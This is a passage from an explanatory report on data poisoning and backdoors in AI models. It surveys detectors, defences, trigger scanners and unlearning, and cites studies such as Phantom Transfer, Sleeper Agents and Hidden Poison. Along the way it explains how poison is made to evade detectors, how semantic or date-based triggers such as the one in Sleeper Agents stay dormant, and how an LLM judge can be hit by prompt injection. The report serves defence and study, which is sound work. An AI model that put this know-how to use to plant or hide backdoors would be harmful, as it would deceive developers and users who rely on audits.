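Unlike quality filters, which remove text that looks bad for any reason, poison detectors look for traces of an attack, such as a word that turns up far too often. Researchers judge a detector by its catch rate, which is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples it flags. They measure both by planting the poison themselves, so published catch rates apply only to attacks that somebody has already thought of.

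### Unusual words and improbable text

The simplest detector counts words. For two datasets of the same size, it gives each word the score

count in the suspect dataset / count in a trusted dataset

and flags examples that contain high-scoring words. (A word missing from the trusted dataset gets a count of 1 there, to avoid dividing by zero.) An invented trigger word in 200 examples scores 200, while "kettle", with 30 uses against 25, scores 1.2. When Draganov and colleagues tried this kind of detector on a dataset with the invented trigger "BadMagick", it flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones.

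Counting works less well when the trigger is a common word or name, because the attacker's uses add little to the normal count. It is also harder to apply to a web crawl, because there is rarely a trusted dataset to compare the crawl with, and every new product name or spelling mistake looks like an invented word.

Other detectors look for improbable text by measuring its perplexity, which is very high for random characters. This method can fail, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where the poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones in all three datasets tested. In a collection of tweets, the median was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. A perplexity filter with its false positive rate held below 5% caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two.

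In the same paper, flagging examples whose answers a partly trained model predicts badly also failed, because the model nearly always predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones. Discarding the most predictable examples would have worked here, but a defender doesn't know in advance whether poisoned examples will be unusually easy or unusually hard to predict, and a careful attacker could design them to be about as predictable as typical clean examples.

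### Patterns inside a trained model

A trigger that looks innocent in the text may still stand out in a model's internal calculations. As a model processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. Examples that the model processes similarly have similar representations. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data, look for unusual groups among the representations, remove the examples in those groups, and train again from scratch.

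Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes all the examples with one label and splits their representations into two clusters. In the earlier example of the bank, the model approves most applications because of the applicant's finances, but a few because they contain "cobalt heron". Those few should form their own small cluster. Clean data can also contain small clusters, such as applications from farmers, so someone has to check what the examples in the cluster have in common.

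Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. For each label, they compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from every example's representation Rᵢ. They then find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. The score is

((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

and it is large for examples that lie far from the average in that direction, on either side. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples there could be, removes one and a half times that many from the top of the list, and retrains. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version without the square that flags only high scores. That version can miss the poison, because v could equally well point the opposite way.

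The method works because the trigger is the same in every poisoned example and predicts the label perfectly, so training amplifies it. Let ε be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and D the distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε) × D²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the clean data's own variance, v points roughly towards the poison.

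Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In 14 of the 16 main tests, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst case 57 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, which suggests it needs training to amplify the difference between poisoned and clean images.

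Rare poison is much harder to find this way. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The required distance grows quickly as the poisoned share falls:

| Share poisoned | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
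| 250 in a billion | 4,900σ |

Smaller distances may be enough in practice, since the researchers did not try to find the best constant. But attackers can succeed with less than a 5% share. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports experiments on code models in which a 1% poison rate was enough for a 100% attack success rate. Pretraining text also has no labels for dividing it into groups, so the poison would have to stand out from the whole crawl to be detected.

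### Poison made to look normal

All these detectors rely on poisoned examples differing from clean ones in a way the defender has chosen to measure. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018; journal version 2022) tested attacks designed to evade such measurements. They used linear classifiers and five detectors, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. One detector measured an example's distance from the average of its class, and another measured its distance from its five nearest neighbours. The other three used the line between the class averages, the model's errors, and the main patterns of variation in the data.

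Older attacks, designed without detectors in mind, all failed against these five defences, but the three new attacks got past all of them. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

Detectors that compare examples with their neighbours flag isolated examples, so an attacker who controls many examples can evade them by grouping the poisoned ones so that they are each other's close neighbours. Grouping also defeats filters that remove examples the model fits badly, because fitting a group lowers the training loss more than fitting one stray example. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of activation clustering and spectral signatures.

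Koh and colleagues generously assumed that their attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Their poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not have formed readable sentences, so a person might have noticed them. Even so, a detector's high catch rate means little if the test attacks were not designed to evade it.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

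After a model has misbehaved, an investigator can start from the bad answer and look for the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of example z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient, g, is how the model's loss on an example changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The influence is high when learning from z changes the parameters in a way that also makes q more likely. For a large model, H is far too big to compute, so researchers use approximations. The simplest leaves H out and compares the two gradients.

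In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such estimates find the right examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. This showed which behaviour depended on those sentences. On average, the examples with the highest influence were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the real effect of removing examples.

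Standard influence estimates can be useless for finding backdoor examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included backdoor examples. Only 3% to 5% of the 100 examples that an ordinary influence function ranked highest were poisoned, about the same as random selection would give. Their own method uses representations instead of parameters. It looks for training examples that are similar to a request both in the model's representation and in the change to that representation that would make the answer more likely. At least 99.9% of its top 100 were poisoned.

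An investigator with results that precise could use lineage records to find the supplier of the poisoned examples. But the method needs a bad answer to start from, and a backdoor produces none until somebody enters the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to screening data. Calculating gradients for every training example also takes about as much computing power as training on the data once.

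### A language model as judge

A language model can read each example and judge whether it looks malicious. Unlike a method that counts words, it can recognise a harmful answer in any wording. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a judge that had no description of the attack found all the "BadMagick" examples. It also flagged 6% of the other examples, and 7.8% of the examples in a dataset with no poison.

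A judge given a description of the attack can also find subtler poison. One test used a set of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona, and the judge caught every poisoned example with almost no false positives. It did equally well on a dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word counter caught nothing. In another test, the attacker hid a code in harmless variations between answers. A judge given the code removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

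Real defenders seldom have such a description. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a judge and three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most of the set-ups caught none of the poison. The judge checked each example for safety, privacy and relevance to the task, but the poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, with nothing harmful in them.

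Price is less of an obstacle than it used to be. If a small model could check a thousand documents for ten cents, checking the 3.15 billion documents in Dolma 3's final mix would cost about $315,000. But at a false positive rate of 7.8%, the model would flag about 246 million harmless documents. An attacker could also put instructions to the model in a document, as in any indirect prompt injection.

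### TraceGuard: comparing pictures with their text

When a dataset contains both images and text, a detector can also compare the two. Earlier filters mostly check whether an image matches its caption, so they miss attacks that use plausible captions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines relationships across the whole dataset. Its premise is that a small group of poisoned examples can change a model only by repeatedly teaching it the same thing, and that this repetition is hard to hide.

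TraceGuard first uses CLIP, a public model, to turn every picture and text into a representation. It then calculates six measures for each pair. One of them is

support = average similarity between a pair's text and the texts of the 10 most similar pictures

Suppose a picture of a Renault comes with text about a Citroën. The most similar pictures are mostly Renaults with text about Renaults, so they give the Citroën text little support. Other measures count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit its neighbours better.

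The program combines these measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%. Unusual but clean pairs tend to stand out in one ranking, and poisoned pairs in several. The program then looks for a group of pairs with much higher counts than the rest, refines the group using shared phrases or sudden jumps in the measures, and removes it. The defender does not need to know the poison rate or train a model on the suspect data.

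Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack success rate was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of them in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate test, removing all of them reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the examples TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

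TraceGuard missed one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four tested poison rates below 5%. When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of another attack, the catch rate fell from 100% to about 13%. The attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.5%, which is still fairly low. Changing both pictures and text to hide BadCLIP++ was more successful at avoiding detection, but it also made the attack much weaker.

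TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean dataset from mixed sources. A defender therefore can't take a large removal as evidence of an attack.

### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. A detector has a catch rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. In general,

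share of flagged items that are poisoned = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of the data that is poisoned, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate. Here the answer is about one in 4,000.

Reviewing the flagged documents by hand is therefore impractical. At a minute each, a million documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The reviewer would see a poisoned document roughly once every eight working days, and might not recognise it. A false positive rate of 5%, which is more typical of the experiments above, would produce 50 million false alarms and more than 400 years of work.

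However, developers can remove everything flagged without losing much data. A million documents is only 0.1% of the dataset, and developers already discard nearly all the pages they crawl. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for an attack to succeed.

An attacker could respond to detection by planting more poisoned documents. If the detector catches a fraction c of them, the attacker must get 250/(1 − c) into the dataset for 250 to remain. With a catch rate of 99%, that is 25,000 documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, the attacker would have to reach about 19 million crawled pages instead of 190,000. With a catch rate of 6%, the attacker needs only 266 documents, so the detector is almost worthless. Automatic removal can therefore work well, provided the 99% also holds for attacks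 the detector's designers have never seen.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, is the hardest published test of that condition. This variant of subliminal learning, described earlier, uses short answers to everyday questions from a model with a hidden bias in favor of some subject. The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers used Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 requests, and had Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1 write the answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on the resulting data.

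To measure success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often the model named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after each of 11 defences, with poison written by Gemma 3.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
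| Word counts | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, with a clean copy for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge without a description of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
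| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Random removal serves as a control, and none of the ten actual defences stopped the attack for all four subjects. The word counters and judges caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean data they wrongly flagged. The judge with a full description was told the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the answers. It flagged British-sounding answers, such as "Tea. Rain." in reply to a request for two examples of a liquid, but removing these made little difference.

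Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the best defences marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the attack success rate by more than half for three subjects in GPT-4.1 mini, though the rate for the United Kingdom rose. In the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing had less effect on most subjects. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. The large reductions are probably real, but a model that still names the attacker's choice in a quarter of its answers is not safe to release.

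The researchers don't know exactly what carries the preference. Their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that the poison lies neither solely in the examples related to the target nor solely in the phrasing. In the comments, one of them adds that they cannot point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

A dataset can carry a strong signal even when no single example does. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve, and poisoning raises the average score by 0.05 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of clean examples would then flag about 5.5% of poisoned ones. But across 52,000 examples, the average would be above the clean average by 0.05 × √52,000, or about 11 standard errors, which is far too much to be chance. Training also adds up the effects of all the examples, so it can respond to a slant that a judge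 reading one answer at a time can't see.

A defender could look for such a slant by comparing whole datasets, but would need a clean dataset of the same kind and some idea of what to measure. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these comparisons with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

The attack has important limits. Most of the fine-tuning sets were entirely poisoned, and success depends on the poisoned share. The researchers did not test the attack in pretraining or reinforcement learning, or check whether human reviewers would notice anything odd. The results were also hard to predict. In tests with 30 public figures as targets, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model mentioned Marie Curie 58 percentage points more often after training, but its answers about George Orwell and Pablo Picasso did not change.

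The attack best suits a dishonest supplier of machine-written fine-tuning data, who controls every answer in the file. A customer who runs all ten defences on that file could still train a slanted model.

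## Limiting damage during and after training

Some poisoned data will get past every filter and detector, so developers also need to limit the damage it can do. Certain training methods put a mathematical limit on the influence of a few examples. Tests on the finished model may reveal a problem before release. If they miss it, the developer has to repair or replace a model that people are already using.

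### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the models' most common answer. A hash of each item determines its part, so adding one item never moves the others. A poisoned item can therefore corrupt only one model.

Suppose 50 models sort an email. Of these, 34 vote for "spam", 10 for "personal" and 6 for "newsletter". Each model that an attacker turns from "spam" to "personal" narrows the lead by two. After 11 such changes the vote is 23 to 21, and "spam" still wins. A twelfth makes it 22 to 22, and the rule for breaking ties might favour the attacker. The number of added or deleted items that the answer is certain to withstand is

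(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2, rounded down

where the 1 allows for losing a tie. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one item and adding another.

More models can give a higher guarantee, but each learns from less data. The table shows this trade-off on three image datasets. The third column gives the number of changes the vote can withstand and still be right on half of the test images.

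| Dataset | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Digits are so easy to recognise that 3,000 models trained on about 20 pictures each still vote accurately. On the harder tasks, adding more models soon makes them too inaccurate to agree, which lowers the guarantee.

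This defense is impractical for a large language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 80% voted for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the developer would need 835. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 12 billion, roughly what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest models. The developer would also have to run all 501 for every answer.

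The guarantee is pessimistic because it is calculated as if one poisoned document could corrupt a whole model, whereas Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. With ten models, 250 documents spread evenly would put 25 in each part of the data. An attacker who could choose where each document went would still need about 1,500 to place 250 in each of six parts. A vote among ten models might therefore make an attack considerably harder, but it would carry no guarantee, and each model would have only a tenth of the data.

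Voting works much better when only the labels are in doubt. In a variant of the method, every model first learns general visual features from all the pictures without their labels, then uses the labels from only its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, and for half of the test pictures they withstood 392 false labels. In the earlier example of a labelling firm, someone with 5% of the accounts would control about 360 labels in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, just under those 392.

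A better algorithm may not improve these numbers by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Any defence would then give almost no protection to a subject with barely enough examples to learn from.

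The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend combining several different models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This helps only if the models learned from different data. Chatbots from three companies could all have learned the same backdoor from Common Crawl.

### Adding noise to training

As mentioned earlier, differential privacy protects personal data and can also limit the effect of poison. The usual method caps the size of each example's contribution to a parameter update and then adds random noise. Because of the noise, the same data can produce many different models. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set S of possible models, such as all those with a certain backdoor. The guarantee is

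P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

With differentially private training, one poisoned item can multiply the chance of a backdoored model by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, δ. A smaller ε therefore means stronger protection. For k poisoned items, the limit rises to e^(kε), a rule that *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls group privacy.

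Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this means for an attacker. Suppose a score measures how far the model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. When δ is zero, dividing that score by τ takes at least

k = (1/ε) × ln τ

poisoned items, rounded up. To get ten times closer to the goal, an attacker needs at least 24 items if ε is 0.1, but perhaps only 2 if ε is 2.

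*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained this way, with 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a clean training run had a one-in-a-million chance of producing some unwanted behaviour. One poisoned sequence could raise that chance to at most about 7 in a million, and three could raise it to about 400 in a million. With six, the limit is about 16%, and with seven the guarantee no longer sets a limit.

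A single web page might use up that protection, because the VaultGemma team sampled some documents up to seven times and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. The 250 gibberish documents would fill at least 411 sequences, so keeping the limit in this example below 100% would require an ε of about 0.03, roughly one-sixtieth of VaultGemma's.

The noise already makes the model much less capable. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of questions in a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Its developers say it performs about as well overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

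An attack can still fail when the guarantee no longer holds. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple classifiers trained with differential privacy, the attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. Differential privacy may therefore offer somewhat more protection in practice than the theory guarantees. It seems best suited to fine-tuning on data from many users, where the operator can also limit how much data each person contributes.

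### Outnumbering the poison

The joint guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. It limits this advice to cases where the poisoned examples are few and the developer adds the clean data during training.

The first condition offers little reassurance about backdoors, because a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to create one. Adding 99,000 clean examples to a set of 1,000 that includes 30 poisoned ones would lower the attack success rate only from 80% to 76%, according to the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results.

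The source of the extra data also matters. If an attacker has poisoned a certain share of the web, a crawl twice as large will contain twice as many poisoned pages, which may help the attacker when success depends on the number of poisoned documents. The guidance mentions data augmentation (making slightly altered copies of existing examples) as another way to get more data, but this will also copy any poison the developer has not yet found.

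The advice makes more sense for planted opinions and general slants, which compete with clean text on the same subject. A hospital worried about false claims about a rare disease could add a few hundred reliable articles on it, which would probably help more than another billion pages on other subjects. Adding clean text would work against a backdoor only if the developer knew the trigger and could include examples of correct behaviour when it appears.

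### Testing the finished model

The fixed questions developers ask every new version can reveal a slant only on the subjects they cover, and they are nearly useless for finding a secret trigger phrase. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about a million years.

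Testers can more easily find triggers that occur naturally. They can repeat the same tasks with different dates, company names, languages and file paths, and look for changes in the model's behavior that the task doesn't explain. However, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is several small strings spread over a conversation, and one in which it is the act of fine-tuning the model.

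Automated audits use another model to write the questions instead of relying on a fixed set. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and a second judges the conversation. Draganov and colleagues ran Petri on models poisoned with their *Phantom Transfer* attack, and the scores barely differed from those for a clean model.

Direct questions worked better. The researchers asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off about the answers. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for the clean model. With so many false alarms, one flag is weak evidence, and an auditor would have to compare how often the suspect model and a clean model are flagged. The test also suited this attack unusually well, because the attack changes what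 a model names as its favourite. Questions about favourites would not expose a habit of writing insecure code.

The researchers then built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Ronald Reagan made the models more likely to favour Catholicism. Direct questioning and starting the model's answer for it with words such as "My loyalty is to" both did much worse on these models. An auditor who never mentions Reagan sees mostly normal behaviour.

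### Searching for the trigger

Someone who has the model's parameters can search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

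The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Many of the resulting texts are near-copies of poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar texts and extracts the recurring fragments, which leaves far fewer candidate triggers than the whole vocabulary would.

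Next, it puts each candidate fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

score = average of (a × A + b × H + c × L)

Here A is the amount of attention that flows from the prompt to the fragment, H is the entropy of the output (how many different continuations are likely), L is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, and a, b and c are fixed weights. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and L, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

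The search does not have to find the exact trigger. The trigger in the main test was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that other words could activate backdoors.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence when triggered and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

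All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are concentrated. A model may not memorise 250 documents scattered through trillions of tokens well enough to reproduce them. The tests also used fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches to the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send requests to a commercial model cannot use it. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence.

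Detection methods that rely on memorisation may miss some backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model that they trained themselves. They instead train a public model that they believe is clean to copy the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, because the trigger is absent from those prompts. The two models then disagree most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger.

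One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Milder prompts about the books also produced unusual disagreement, which would give an investigator a clue. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the top ten, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order.

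These results depend on having prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar groups. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but not for a meaningless string, which has no naturally similar prompts.

Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", remain difficult to identify even when the investigator knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to the condition that triggers it. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

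### Telling drift from an attack

Two of the joint guidance's own examples of data drift can happen overnight: a data source switching from miles to kilometres, and a merger changing who needs access to which files. These examples don't fit its rule of thumb that a slow decline suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack.

A more reliable test is to keep a set of old inputs with known answers and run them through the current model. If the model still does well on these but badly on new inputs, the world has probably changed. If it does worse on the old inputs after an update, the update introduced the problem, through poison, bad data or a programming error. If nobody has changed the model since it last worked properly, newly poisoned training data cannot be the cause, but a backdoor from an earlier training run could be. For example, a backdoor that responds to the current year,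 like the one in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, could activate on 1 January without any update.

A dormant backdoor causes neither a slow nor an abrupt change. If the trigger appears in a share q of requests and works with probability s, accuracy falls by

q × s

which is zero until somebody uses the trigger. Even then, the fall may be too small to see. Suppose a company checks 10,000 answers a day and finds 95% of them correct. Chance alone will move that figure by about 0.2 percentage points from one day to the next. A backdoor that spoils one answer in 10,000 lowers it by 0.01 points.

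Operators therefore need to look at individual actions as well as averages. They should investigate a single command that sends a password file to an unknown server, even if the agent completed every other task that day correctly.

### Removing poison after training

Suppose a company retrains its customer-service chatbot every month, and in June it discovers a backdoor in a batch of data it bought in March. If it has lineage records, it can see that every version since March used the batch. The quickest remedy is to roll back to the February version. The company can then retrain from that version on the later data, without the bad batch.

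It also has to look for anything else the poisoned versions influenced, because deleting the March batch doesn't undo that influence. Those versions may have generated training examples for a smaller model, or conversations that went into the next month's training data.

Rolling back saves much less work when the poison is in a pretraining crawl. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a long training run and can restart from any of them. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the run, the first will appear on average 0.4% of the way in, so restarting from a clean checkpoint would mean repeating nearly all of the run.

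Retraining from scratch removes the effect of the poisoned items that the developer has found and deleted, but the new model still trains on any that were missed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining fails when the remaining poison is enough to bring the trigger back. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 250 would remain.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without fully retraining the model. Researchers developed it largely so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on a poisoned image classifier and a poisoned version of GPT-2 that judged film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples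 and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

None of the eight methods matched retraining against every attack. They worked best against an attack that lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train it on only the clean pictures raised that to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same treatment typically failed against attacks aimed at particular pictures. Three of the methods left the classifier no better than random guessing. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

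Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures and checked both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so the change is harder to undo. They also move the parameters at right angles to the direction in which clean examples move them, so more clean training does little to reverse the change. This fits the earlier finding that clean data without the trigger hardly weakens a backdoor.

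A standard privacy test made the same eight methods look more effective than they were. The test is used to infer from a model's behaviour whether a certain example was in its training data, and by that measure most of the methods appeared to work. A more sensitive test, based on faint noise that the researchers had added to some examples, showed that traces of the deleted data remained. A supplier that says it has "unlearned" a poisoned batch should therefore show results for the attack itself, such as its success rate with the trigger before and after unlearning.

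Some methods try to remove poison when only some of the poisoned examples are known. Schoepf and Foster's method weakens the parameters that matter most to the known examples, in the hope that the undiscovered ones rely on the same parameters. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier version of the technique, and removed poison more effectively.

A developer who knows the trigger has other options, but they carry risks too. Training the model to behave well when the trigger is present may only make it more selective about when it misbehaves. In *Sleeper Agents*, training on prompts that set off the bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. The developer can also switch off the internal features involved. *LLM Forensics* (2026) could suppress a backdoor this way in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that changed language in response to a trigger.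 But the features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so a developer could disable the wrong ones and believe the problem was solved. After any such repair, it makes sense to test partial and altered versions of the trigger as well as the original.

Deleting data can set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who plants two groups of examples, one harmful and one that cancels its effect. A model trained on both groups behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the second group, perhaps as a privacy request. Once the developer retrains the model or makes it unlearn those examples, it misclassifies a picture the attacker chose. The researchers demonstrated the attack on three collections of photographs. Developers who train on user data have to honour many genuine deletion requests, so they should repeat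 their full set of tests after each round of deletions, as they would after adding new data.

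## Vetting AI applications, models and suppliers

Most organisations that use AI never train a model, so they can't filter the training data and rely on someone else to repair the model. Suppose a law firm buys LeaseCheck, a program that looks for unusual clauses in commercial leases. The seller, a small company called Hartwell, fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model on a collection of leases and runs it on rented cloud computers.

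The law firm inherits the faults of everything the product is built on. Poisoned examples among Hartwell's leases could teach the program to overlook one landlord's clauses. A backdoor in the base model could survive Hartwell's fine-tuning, as backdoors often do. Hartwell has probably never seen the base model's training data, so it may be able to tell the law firm little more than the model's name.

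The firm's own documents also create a risk if Hartwell trains the next version of LeaseCheck on leases that customers upload. One client's confidential rent could turn up in an answer to another firm. Every customer would also gain some influence over LeaseCheck, including any who want it to treat a harsh clause as normal.

### The eight-country guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre revised its AI supply-chain guidance in March 2026 with partners in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. For software and hardware, the advice is mostly to apply existing security practice. The advice specific to AI is mainly about data and models, and it comes with seven key questions buyers can ask a vendor.

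The guidance doesn't specify what counts as a good answer. The table pairs a shortened version of each question with evidence a buyer could reasonably request.

| Key question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
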